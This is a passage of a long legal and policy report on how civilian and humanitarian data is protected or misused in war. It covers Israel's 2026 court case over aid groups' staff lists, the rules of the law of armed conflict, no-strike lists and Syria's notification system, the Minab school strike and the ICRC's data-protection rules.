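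Subjecting the UN to every host country's data law would be worse, since the governments that refugees have fled could write rules giving themselves access. An independent body that had power over the agencies but did not answer to any single government would avoid this. Convention 108+ is a partial model, because international organisations can join it and accept outside evaluation without submitting to national courts.

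### Who can enforce the rules in wartime

Each EU country has a data-protection authority that can ban a transfer, order an organisation to delete data and impose fines. In the invented case, the authority would have power over the charity but not over the ministry's intelligence work. It could act only if it found out about the transfer, and a law under Article 23 might prevent the charity from telling the parents.

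The parents also have rights under the GDPR, even though they live outside the EU, because the charity is established in an EU country. A mother in one of the villages could complain to that country's data-protection authority or sue the charity for compensation. In practice she would have to survive the war, learn of the transfer and find a lawyer abroad. If the charity were American and had no EU office, the GDPR would give her no claim.

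Human rights law can apply to the army itself. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but governments can partly suspend that right in wartime, as Ukraine did in 2022. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had no jurisdiction over people in Georgia during the active fighting of 2008, so they could not rely on the convention for what happened to them then. The court took a broader view of jurisdiction in a 2025 case about Ukraine, but by then Russia had left the convention, and the events were up to eleven years old.

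American courts acted much faster in the Medicaid data dispute, in which more than twenty states had the money and standing to sue. The judge had power over both the agency that held the data and the one that wanted it, and neither was at war. Even so, ICE twice received files that the judge had barred. A European regulator would have far less chance of getting a vaccination register back from an army, so the law protects the parents best if the charity refuses to send any data.

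## The 2026 court case over aid workers' names in Gaza and the West Bank

A charity that refuses to give a government data may lose its permission to work. In 2026, aid groups told Israel's High Court of Justice that European data-protection law forbade them to give their employees' names to Israel, a party to the conflict. Israel wanted the names so it could check the employees for links to armed groups. Nobody showed that Israel had used the lists in AI software or planned to.

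### What Israel asked for

Foreign aid groups used to register with Israel's social affairs ministry, and their foreign staff needed that registration to get visas. The ministry stopped processing applications after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In December 2024 the government gave the task to a team led by the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs. According to the judgment in the case, *High Court of Justice 69668-02-26 AIDA The Association of International Development Agencies* (2026), the team also includes the Shin Bet security service, the police, the defence ministry's economic counter-terrorism bureau and the military body Cogat.

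The team's rules, published in March 2025, set out two stages. A group first registers as an organisation, then applies for a recommendation for each foreign worker who needs a visa. The dispute was about section 5.1(8), a first-stage rule that requires the group to list everyone who manages or carries out its work. The list must include full names, contact details, passport numbers for foreigners and ID numbers for Palestinians.

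Even if a group hands over its staff list, the team can refuse it for reasons unrelated to its staff, such as denying Israel's existence as a Jewish and democratic state. Devex's *Aid groups win court reprieve from Gaza ban* lists supporting legal proceedings against Israelis as another reason. By March 2026 the team had received 129 applications, approved 30 and denied 19, according to JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel’s aid organization vetting system*.

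On 30 December 2025 Israel notified 37 organisations that their registrations would expire the next day. They had 60 days to wind down their work in Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, unless they completed the new registration.

### MSF's offer and refusal

One of them was the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, which had lost 15 colleagues in Gaza since October 2023. On 23 January 2026 it offered, as an exception, to share a limited list of Palestinian and foreign staff who had expressly agreed to be named. According to *MSF will not share staff information about its colleagues in Palestine*, the charity wanted assurances that Israel would use the names only for the stated administrative purpose and would not endanger anyone. It also wanted full control of its staffing and medical supplies, and an end to communications that defamed it.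 MSF said it could not get Israel to discuss concrete assurances, and on 30 January it announced that it would share no names.

MSF's first condition was an agreement limiting what the data could be used for. This was sensible, since a promise made before the transfer might have given MSF something to enforce later. Relying on staff consent was less convincing, and the High Court later noted that employees' consent is doubtful because their employers have power over them.

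### The petition and the injunction

On 22 February the Association of International Development Agencies (AIDA), an umbrella body, and 18 aid groups asked the High Court to intervene. The groups included four national sections of MSF. CARE brought a separate petition. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches* (2026) summarises the main petition, which made three arguments against the lists.

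The European Commission has found, in an adequacy decision, that Israeli law protects personal data well enough for organisations to send it to Israel from the EU. The petitioners' first argument was that this decision does not apply to the occupied territories, where their local staff live and work, so sending the lists would expose them to heavy fines. They also relied on *Schrems II*, a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective legal remedy against American surveillance.

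The petitioners also invoked data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose requires. They said that thousands of local employees' phone numbers and contact details went beyond this and endangered the employees. They proposed that independent bodies screen staff against sanctions lists, or that donors audit the groups' own vetting, so that Israel would not need the names.

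Finally, they invoked Article 63 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in war. Under Article 63, an occupying power may not require changes in the personnel or structure of relief societies that would harm their work, except through temporary measures for urgent security reasons.

The petitioners also submitted opinions from the Norwegian and Dutch data-protection authorities. The GDPR lets an organisation disclose data for a "legitimate interest", its own or someone else's, if that interest outweighs the risk to the people concerned. According to Israel's High Court of Justice, the Norwegian authority concluded that the lists failed this test. It called the demand "excessive collection of personal data" for purposes that seemed to include "security vetting and political screening". The Dutch authority took a similar view. These opinions carried more weight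 than ordinary expert evidence because the two authorities can fine some of the petitioners, such as the Norwegian Refugee Council and Oxfam Novib.

On 27 February the court froze the closures. Shaina Low, a spokeswoman for the Norwegian Refugee Council, said in the group's *Palestine* (2026) that the court had recognised a genuine legal dispute over European data law. That probably read too much into the order, which the judges issued "without taking any position", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Low was right that the order would not restore visas or access. Daily Sabah's *Israel still blocking Gaza aid despite court order* reports that a director at one of the charities said in April that Israel was still rejecting foreign staff and supplies. The court had heard the case on 23 March. Médecins du Monde's *Humanitarian organizations reaffirm decision to pursue petition before Israel’s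 High Court* (2026) reports that 18 groups decided that week to continue with it.

### How the court answered

Three judges rejected the petitions on 19 May. Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz, who wrote the judgment, said first that the GDPR is not part of Israeli law and does not bind Israel. She added that even a real conflict between Israel's rules and European law would not make the rules unlawful.

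This was enough to defeat the European argument in an Israeli court. But her reading of the GDPR does not bind the Norwegian authority either, so the Norwegian Refugee Council could comply with the judgment and still be fined in Norway. Even if European law gives a group grounds to refuse, it cannot require Israel to let the group stay.

The court held that the EU's adequacy decision for Israel covers the lists because the aid groups send them directly to ministry computers inside Israel, where Israeli privacy law applies. The court's argument is stronger than the petitioners' on this point, since the rules on transfers depend mainly on where the recipient is. The petitioners' use of *Schrems II* in effect challenges the adequacy decision itself, which only the EU's Court of Justice can strike down. However, an adequacy decision only lifts the restriction on sending data abroad, and a group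 still needs a legal basis for disclosing the data at all.

To show that a legal basis exists, the court cited GDPR provisions that allow processing for a task in the public interest and let member states restrict people's rights to protect national security. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because those provisions require a basis in EU or member state law, and Israeli law is neither. Israel's security could still count as a legitimate interest, but the Norwegian and Dutch authorities had already considered and rejected that argument.

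The court replied that the two authorities had confused the lists with the fuller information that groups submit when they apply for foreign workers' visas, which nobody had challenged. If the court is right, their opinions carry less weight. Section 5.1(8) requires only names, numbers and contact details, none of which fall into the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion. The court therefore considered the intrusion on privacy limited and outweighed by the need to keep armed groups out of aid work.

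But a short list can still be dangerous, because ID numbers and phone numbers are easy to match with other databases. Israel also controls the Palestinian population register, so it probably already had most of the Palestinian names and ID numbers. It would mainly learn from the lists who works for which aid group and how to reach them. That is less than the petitioners' argument suggests, but it is the information someone would need to pick out aid workers from the rest of the population.

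The aid groups said they already vet applicants themselves by interviewing them, checking references and comparing names with UN and EU sanctions lists. The court held that an alternative to the state's method must be equally effective, and that checks against public lists are less effective.

This was the government's strongest point. JNS cites the case of Fadi al-Wadiya, an MSF employee whom the Israeli military described in 2024 as a rocket specialist for Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military released photographs of him in the group's uniform, and MSF denied that he was a terrorist. Whether or not the military was right about him, sanctions lists do not name every member of an armed group, and an intelligence service may have information that an employer cannot get.

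But the government may not need every name to run its own check. With a cryptographic method called private set intersection, two parties can compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Israel could use it to learn which aid workers were on its list of suspects without seeing the other names. Someone would have to limit the size of that list, because if Israel entered the whole population register, it would get every Palestinian employee's name. When the court considered privacy, it compared full disclosure only with self-vetting.

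The government told the court in February that at least 41 aid groups, 14 of them from EU countries, had already supplied some or all of the information, so these transfers are documented. The court took this as a sign that there was no real conflict with European law. The transfers are good evidence that groups could comply, but not that complying was lawful. The figure also includes groups that gave only part of the information, and a charity with a few employees in Gaza takes a smaller risk by complying than MSF does.

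### Article 63

The court doubted that Article 63 applied. It noted that Israeli judges have never settled whether the Fourth Geneva Convention governs Gaza during hostilities, although Israel accepts a duty to let in necessary aid. The court drew partly on its own March 2025 ruling on aid to Gaza, in which it had treated that duty as relative, according to Just Security's *Limited Protection*. It noted that the ruling also described attempts by armed groups to take over aid shipments.

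On the article itself, the court said a request for names does not require a group to change its staff. It dismissed as vague the claim that the lists would indirectly lead to staff changes, and said a group could challenge an unlawful decision about a particular employee.

The court is right about the request for names taken alone. But the government wanted the names to keep members of armed groups out of aid organisations, so if it found one, it would presumably expect the organisation to remove him. The petitioners could fairly call that a required change of personnel, though they would still have had to show that such changes would harm their work. Israel could also cite the exception for urgent security reasons, but that exception is for temporary measures, and a permanent registration system is hard to fit within it.

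Yotam Ben-Hillel, the petitioners' lawyer, said the ruling reflected "the marginal status accorded to international law" in Israeli courts, according to Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026).

### What Israel may do with the names later

The court said the lists were for access control and security checks, including preventing the diversion of aid to armed groups. It listed some protections: the ministry must keep the names on government computers under the supervision of Israel's privacy regulator, it was registering the database with that regulator, and any use for national security must be necessary and proportionate.

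The court's chapter on privacy sets no deadline for deleting the names and does not forbid the ministry from passing them to the army. The Shin Bet already has a representative on the team that receives them. In 2023 Israel adopted special rules for data from Europe, to bring its law closer to the EU's, but the court pointed out that they exempt uses needed for national security. "Security checks" could mean looking up each employee once before registration, or searching the list again whenever an intelligence officer has a new suspect. An employee would be unlikely to learn of the later searches and so could hardly challenge them.

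The petitioners feared retaliation against their staff and objected to gathering information for one side. Neither their published summary nor the court's reasoning on privacy mentions AI. An army could add a list of aid workers' names to a scoring system like Lavender, but in this case that is only a fear.

### After the deadline

The judgment gave the petitioners 30 days, until 18 June, to complete their applications. The Jerusalem Post reported that the team would then review the applications of groups that complied, and that the others would have to stop work in Gaza and the West Bank immediately.

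On 9 June, 21 governments and the EU commissioner for crisis management urged Israel not to apply the rules in their current form. They acknowledged Israel's security concerns but warned that the rules would severely limit aid groups' work. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law* (2026) lists Norway and the Netherlands among the signatories.

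The deadline does not seem to have caused an immediate collapse in aid. The UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) wrote on 26 June that relief continued "at scale across all sectors", despite restrictions and a lack of money. Three days after the deadline, 31 emergency medical teams were working in Gaza with 65 foreign staff. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) mentions no group that had closed or lost its registration, but it covers the aid effort as a whole and would not necessarily record what happened to each petitioner. It remains publicly unclear which petitioners handed over their lists, which stopped work, and whether Israel made any of them leave.

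In July a different panel of the High Court heard petitions from Save the Children, the Swedish group Diakonia and the Italian group CESVI, all of which Israel had refused to register. The hearing was about the reasons for refusal, such as alleged links to Hamas and statements that Israel considered delegitimising, not staff lists. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*, the judges advised the groups to drop the case. They doubted that a lack of registration stopped anyone from providing aid, rather than just making it less convenient. The groups answered that Israel controls the crossings, and that their foreign staff cannot simply enter Gaza or the West Bank as tourists.

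## What the law of armed conflict forbids, and when it requires civilian data

The aid groups that went to Israel's High Court cited the Fourth Geneva Convention, but the article they relied on concerns relief societies' staff and structure and does not mention data. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no general rule of purpose limitation, which would restrict data to the purpose it was collected for. An army that obtains a food register may usually search it and combine it with other information it has. The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit "measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country".

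Article 70 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, forbids the parties to a conflict to divert relief supplies from their intended purpose, unless civilians urgently need the diversion. The rule protects goods such as a family's flour, but it does not cover data about the recipients, such as a list showing where the family lives.

Other rules restrict some reuse by protecting particular people, places or activities. Many come from Additional Protocol I, which the United States and Israel have not joined. Both countries accept that parts of the protocol reflect customary law, which binds every state.

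### Relief workers and medical staff

Parties to a conflict must respect and protect relief workers and let impartial aid pass quickly. They may set technical arrangements for its passage, including searches, so an army can inspect a lorry and ask who is driving it. A demand for the names of everyone who will receive the food is harder to justify, because the names do little to show whether the lorry carries weapons. If the demand stops the aid, it may unlawfully obstruct relief.

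Relief workers also may not exceed the terms of their mission, and a party to the conflict can end the mission of anyone who does. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An aid worker who told troops where to find a man so that they could bomb him would probably be taking a direct part. Registering the same man for food would not count as direct participation, even if the army later stole the file.

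Hospitals and clinics have special protection, which they lose only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning. Article 16 of the protocol also protects medical confidentiality. Nobody may force medical staff to give the enemy information about their patients if the staff believe it would harm the patients or their families. Their own side can demand such information only if its national law requires staff to disclose it. In civil wars, a second protocol makes confidentiality subject to national law, so a government can largely override it, for example by requiring doctors to report gunshot wounds.

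Article 16 protects a doctor who refuses to talk, but does not clearly forbid an army from reading a clinic's files once it has them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, comes closer to forbidding this. It concludes that armies must respect data that medical units need for their work. This rule is mainly meant to stop anyone from deleting or altering patients' records or otherwise disrupting their care. Copying a record leaves it in place, so the rule covers copying less clearly.

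### Whether data is an "object"

IHL forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and states disagree about whether data counts as an object. If it does, deleting a pension register could be as unlawful as bombing the archive that holds the paper version. If it doesn't, the deletion breaks the rules on attacks only if it has further effects, such as physical damage or injuries.

States disagree about whether data is an object, and so whether the ban on attacking civilian objects protects it. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that only tangible things are objects. Denmark's military manual also generally excludes data, and most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed. France holds that the ban protects content such as bank and medical records. Norway treats data as an object that armies may attack only if it is a lawful military target.

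The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. The argument is persuasive for registers that people need to get food or pensions. The strongest objection is that treating all data as objects could make deleting a trivial file an unlawful attack. France's approach partly avoids this problem by focusing on what the data contains.

However, the dispute matters little for military reuse, because IHL defines an attack as an act of violence. Copying a register isn't violent, so even under Norway's view an army can copy it and search it for suspects. The dispute matters more if somebody deletes or falsifies the register. The ICRC warns that opponents may tamper with the data military AI relies on. A false address in an aid register could then endanger whoever lives there.

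Treating data as an object would also have a drawback, because civilian objects can become lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage. The ICRC warns technology companies that this can happen to their infrastructure when a party to the conflict uses it. An aid agency that stored its files in the same data centre as an army could lose them in a lawful attack on the army's systems.

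### Southey's argument about aid sites

Southey argues that collecting data at an aid site can become part of how a war is fought. The test has three questions: whether the data serves risk scores or watchlist checks as well as fair distribution, whether armed actors or security systems can get it, and whether it predictably affects whom soldiers detain or attack.

If the answers point towards a security role, Southey sees several legal consequences. Requiring a face scan for food could unlawfully obstruct relief. If the scan predictably kept people away, the requirement could amount to using starvation as a method of warfare. An army that used noisy or coerced data to label people as threats would struggle to meet its duty to verify targets. Donor states that knew of the transfers and materially helped could share responsibility for the results. Contractors who used the data for targeting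 could lose their protection as civilians.

The starvation claim is the weakest of these, because lawyers usually understand the ban to cover only deliberate deprivation. The claim that a scan obstructs relief does not require proof that anyone meant to starve people. But IHL lets parties regulate aid deliveries, so an online booking system is probably lawful in itself, though a compulsory face scan would need a much better justification.

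Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which Southey does not cite, would strengthen the argument. It forbids coercing protected civilians, in particular to obtain information from them. The ICRC's 1958 commentary gives the loss of ration cards as an example of hidden coercion, and refusing food to anyone who won't be scanned is similar. But the article restricts only a party to the conflict and those acting for it, and its application to Gaza is unsettled in Israeli law.

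Southey's three questions also focus on whoever runs the aid site. If an army steals a register that an agency used only to distribute food, the agency has not taken on a security role, but the people on the register face the same danger.

Southey describes the flow of data from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's sites into targeting systems only as a possibility. The presence of armed contractors makes access by armed actors plausible, but nobody has documented that the data produced a score or led to an attack. Southey therefore explains what would make such a site unlawful, but does not show that these sites were unlawful.

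Southey also wants states to review facial recognition and watchlist software before using it for targeting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A defence ministry's objection that a database is none of these would be weak for software that helps choose whom to attack, since the choice of target matters at least as much as the choice of bomb.

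A thorough review would examine where the software's data came from, and Southey proposes keeping data of humanitarian origin away from the parties to the conflict. But states review their own systems and seldom publish the results. IHL also has no rule of purpose limitation for reviewers to apply.

### Why commanders need civilian data

The law sometimes requires an army to know more about civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also avoid attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that these duties bind the United States as customary law. Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) treats analysts' work as part of verifying a target,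 judging proportionality and taking precautions.

If planners think five people live in a house but forty displaced people have moved in, they may approve a strike they would have rejected with a better count. To get the count right, they need information about where people shelter and what buildings are for, but they seldom need anybody's name.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for mapping civilian locations before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

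### How a no-strike list works

American planners use a no-strike list roughly as follows:

1. Analysts collect the locations of hospitals, schools, places of worship and aid sites from maps, satellite images, intelligence and aid groups' own reports.
2. Other staff propose a target. Under US doctrine, they must confirm that it is a lawful military objective now, and must not simply accept an old label from a database.
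3. Staff compare the target's location with the list. If the two match, the strike cannot go ahead unless the place has lost its protection.
4. If the target is merely near a protected place, planners estimate the civilian harm and may choose a smaller weapon or another time.
5. A military lawyer reviews the target, and a commander decides.
6. After the strike, analysts assess what it hit, and can correct the list if it was wrong.

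Armies also keep a restricted target list of places they may attack only under certain conditions. Neither list changes what the law protects. Additional Protocol I invites parties to tell each other where their hospitals are, but forbids attacks on a hospital even if nobody has reported its location.

The quality of the list depends on the first step. Software can compare a thousand targets with the list in seconds, but it will miss any school that nobody entered.

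### Humanitarian notification in Syria

Humanitarian notification is one way to get places onto a no-strike list, and it covers convoys as well as fixed sites. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, set up a voluntary notification system in Syria in 2014. OCHA passed the locations to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition without checking them. It did not send them to armed opposition groups, or to the Syrian government, which it expected Russia to inform.

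Several of the listed sites came under attack in 2019, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres ordered an inquiry. The UN published a summary in April 2020, and Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces much of it. The table shows four of the cases.

| Site and date in 2019 | Whom OCHA had notified | What happened | The inquiry's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre, 3 May | Russia | An explosion about 15 metres away put it out of service | "Highly probable" that the Syrian government carried out an air strike |
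| Kafr Nabutha health centre, probably 1 and 7 May | Russia | Damage to the building; nobody hurt | "Plausible" that the government and its allies were responsible |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Eleven people killed, five of them children | "Probable" that opposition groups or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham fired |
| Ariha child-protection centre, 28 July | Russia | Front of the building collapsed; one worker slightly hurt | "Highly probable" that the government or its allies carried out an air strike |

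Press accounts differ on how many of the six attacks the inquiry attributed to the government or its allies. Republic World (2020) reported that the inquiry thought them "highly probably" responsible for five. Small Wars Journal counted four, plus one for which their responsibility was only "plausible". Small Wars Journal is right, because the summary uses "plausible" for Kafr Nabutha.

At Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, the coordinates that Russia received were accurate, so a wrong location cannot explain those attacks. But the inquiry could not establish whether the Syrian government had received them. The attackers may not have had the list, may have ignored it, or may have used it to find the sites. The government could also have found a health centre in the middle of a village without the list. Under this report's labels, the notifications and the damage are documented, but the use of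 the list to choose targets is only feared.

Listing a building also did not settle its status, because the notification system did not require the parties to accept that listed sites were humanitarian. In July 2019 Syria's UN ambassador wrote that terrorist groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib province and turned them to military use. The inquiry found nothing to support this claim at Rakaya, where staff were treating patients when the attack came.

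The inquiry could not access some of the evidence it needed. Republic World reports that Syria did not answer repeated requests to visit. The summary names Russia as a recipient of the locations but does not attribute any of the attacks to it. Guterres stressed that the inquiry was not a court and made no legal findings. He nonetheless said that parties to the war had failed in their legal duty to avoid attacking listed sites, according to UN News (2020).

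Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, called the report "mealy-mouthed" and accused the UN of trying not to offend Russia. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* also criticises the inquiry for not acknowledging the UN's mistakes. This second criticism is only partly fair, since the published summary lists many faults in OCHA's procedure, including unclear guidance and inconsistent coordinates.

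Aid groups had lost confidence in the system, and some wrongly thought it replaced the protection they already had under IHL. OCHA changed the system in September 2019. OCHA now maps the coordinates it receives and sends them back to the aid group to confirm. It then gives the notification a reference number, sends it to the parties and asks them to acknowledge it. An aid group can also limit which parties OCHA notifies.

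The inquiry recommended going further and notifying all parties directly, including the Syrian government, unless a group formally objected for security reasons. It also recommended that armed opposition groups take part. This would make it harder for an attacker to plead ignorance, but would also give the locations to more people who might misuse them. The extra risk is small for a clinic in plain view in a city, but it could be much larger for one hidden in a basement, so staff there need the right to refuse.

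In June 2020 Russia withdrew from the arrangement.

### Connecting aid groups to military surveillance software

In 2023 researchers proposed that aid groups send their locations directly to the AI systems that armies use for surveillance and reconnaissance. The software would first verify the sender, for instance through army-issued credentials. It would then compare the reported location with satellite images, public photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Once it accepted the entry, it would send the aid group a confirmation, and it could also send warnings about unexploded munitions nearby.

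The researchers argue that armies have a duty to build such a connection if they can, because they must protect relief workers and often get unreliable data from current systems. Faster checking would help an army that wanted to avoid a clinic but had the wrong coordinates. A record that the army had accepted the location would also make a later claim of ignorance less believable.

But the proposal would do little to protect clinics from an army that attacks them on purpose. It could also expose patients to more surveillance, because checking a hospital against intercepted calls means collecting data on who phones from it. The researchers acknowledge that aid groups would worry about security and that an enemy could feed the system false data. They say the connection should follow humanitarian principles rather than military wishes, but the army would still own the software. An aid group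 that joined one side's system could also look less neutral to the other side.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The city's prosecutor put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Other counts range from at least 165 to more than 175.

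The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received the data.

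The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that at least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

US media reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. According to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software they used to plan strikes, to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its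 responsibility.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. An internal American report also called the strike a human error, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* objects that targeting software shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it sped up decisions based on that intelligence and left fewer chances to check it.

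The middle position fits the evidence best. A wrong label can mislead people without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. But Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran. Checking each target for half an hour would have taken about 500 hours, which is a lot for one shift but not for a large headquarters preparing a war. Since the school was a fixed building, staff could have checked it weeks earlier. Just Security similarly argues that using such old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

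These causes have been reported but not documented, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. A preliminary inquiry found in March that American forces were probably responsible, but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us". In July, the Pentagon told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was continuing (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The same month, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence for months.

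In October, DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months but that officials would withhold it until after the November elections. The investigation was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Minab strongly supports the view that armies need current civilian data, but it does not show that they need aid agencies' registers. The school had a website, and its playground was visible in satellite images. Planners did not need a list of the pupils' names to avoid striking the building.

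### Data that can only protect

Location data that helps protect a site can also help someone attack it, whatever the format, but aid groups can leave out details that protection does not require. A no-strike list needs a site's coordinates, boundaries and use, and the date someone last confirmed them. A count of the people inside can help planners judge the harm from a nearby strike. Patients' names, phone numbers and diagnoses are not needed for either purpose and would help only someone looking for a patient.

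A neutral body could also keep the list and let an army ask whether a proposed target was on or near it. The army would not receive the list itself but could reconstruct it by asking about every square on the map, so the neutral body would have to limit and log the army's questions. Armies would probably refuse to reveal their targets to an outsider before a strike. Private set intersection, which compares encrypted lists, might let an army check its targets without revealing them, but the army could still find the clinics by entering thousands of invented targets.

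Data about a convoy can be set to expire when the convoy arrives. The parties could also promise in writing to use notifications only for protection, keep them out of intelligence databases and let an outsider inspect the logs. The Geneva Conventions allow such special agreements, and one would add the purpose limitation that IHL lacks. However, aid groups would have few ways to enforce the promise during a war, and a government that refused inspectors entry, as Syria in effect did, could break it without being detected.

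Armies can fix the failure reported at Minab without new data from aid groups. They could put an expiry date on every entry in a target database and have the software block a strike until someone has checked the site against recent images. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for protective features in AI tools and so do not get them.

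## How the ICRC restricts the use of its data

An aid agency can rarely check what an army does with civilian data, but it can decide how much to collect and what to hand over. The ICRC cannot withhold all names from armies, because visiting prisoners, carrying messages between separated relatives and searching for missing people can all require naming someone to a party to the conflict.

Most of the ICRC's restrictions are meant to let it search for people without giving armies personal data that the search doesn't require. If a mother asks the ICRC to find a son whom soldiers took away, for example, a delegate has to ask the army about him by name but doesn't have to give it her address.

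### The binding rules

The ICRC's Rules on Personal Data Protection, last revised in April 2025, cover all the personal data the organisation handles. Because the ICRC has legal immunities, the Rules largely take the place of national data-protection law.

ICRC staff must set a specific and legitimate purpose when they collect data, such as reuniting a family or providing medical care. They may process the data further only if the new use is compatible with that purpose, which they judge using a test much like the GDPR's. Even a compatible use is forbidden if the threat to people's interests, rights and freedoms outweighs the benefits. A defence ministry's request to search a vaccination register for fighters would fail under these rules too.

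The rules presume that historical, statistical and scientific uses are compatible with the purpose for which data was collected. A military laboratory could therefore argue that training a model is a scientific use, but it would still have to get the data from the ICRC. Before any transfer, staff must find a legal basis, assess the risks, limit the data to what the recipient needs and make sure the transfer fits the reasonable expectations of the people the data describes. Large or regular transfers normally require a formal agreement. In other cases, the recipient must promise in writing not to pass the data on without the ICRC's consent.

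When an authority asks for data, ICRC staff must agree on a response with the organization's Data Protection Office before replying. Staff may give personal data to an authority or a party to the conflict only if an assessment finds that this is unlikely to create disproportionate risks to the safety of the person concerned, to that person's family or community, or to the ICRC.

The ICRC's restriction falls short of a ban and leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses what is "disproportionate". A ban would also stop a delegate from giving an army a prisoner's name to ask about him, and the prisoner may be safer once his captors know that somebody is looking for him. But the assessment can only predict what the army will do with the name.

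The rules also cover cases where soldiers may pressure the people in the files. When someone asks to see their own file, staff must look for signs that another person forced them to ask. Staff can refuse to delete a file if they suspect that the request came from outside pressure and that deletion would harm the person. For example, a captor might want the ICRC to erase a prisoner's record.

The weakest point is an emergency clause. It lets the ICRC's Directorate take temporary measures on data, after consulting the Data Protection Office, if something threatens the ICRC's mandate, independence or neutrality, or is likely to interrupt its work. The Directorate could use this power to move files out of a country quickly. But it would also have this power if a government threatened to expel the ICRC unless it handed over a list, and the clause does not expressly rule out handing the list over.

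The table compares the current rules with an earlier version published by the ICRC.

| Subject | Earlier version | Version of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The preferred legal basis wherever possible | One of six legal bases, with no stated preference |
| Compatibility of a new purpose | No list of factors | Link between purposes, context and expectations, consequences |
| Data for a party to the conflict | Staff weigh risks to the person, family and community | They also weigh risks to the ICRC |
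| Impact assessment | Required for "specific risks" | Required for high risks |
| Automated decisions | Limits on decisions based only on profiling | Limits on other fully automated decisions too |
| New databases | Staff must submit a proposal to the Data Protection Office | No such requirement in the text |

Not all of these changes make the rules stricter. The higher threshold for impact assessments could let some projects go ahead without one. The missing approval step may make little difference, because the ICRC still lists approving new databases among the Data Protection Office's tasks.

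### Who supervises the ICRC

The Data Protection Office monitors compliance with the rules and handles complaints. Nobody may instruct it on how to do this, and the ICRC may not dismiss or punish the office's staff for doing their job. In urgent cases, the office can order temporary measures itself.

If the office can't settle a complaint, it must refer the case to the Data Protection Commission, which can examine the facts and make binding decisions. The ICRC explains that people can go to the commission directly if the office fails to refer their case. The rules also call for the commission's advice on new technologies and on large or complex data operations that could harm people's rights.

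UNHCR had no body comparable to the ICRC's commission when it registered the Rohingya. But the commission is part of the ICRC's own system and cannot fine anyone. A prisoner whose name reached the wrong intelligence service would have to find out about it and then complain to the organisation that had passed on the name.

### The handbook on consent, risk and AI

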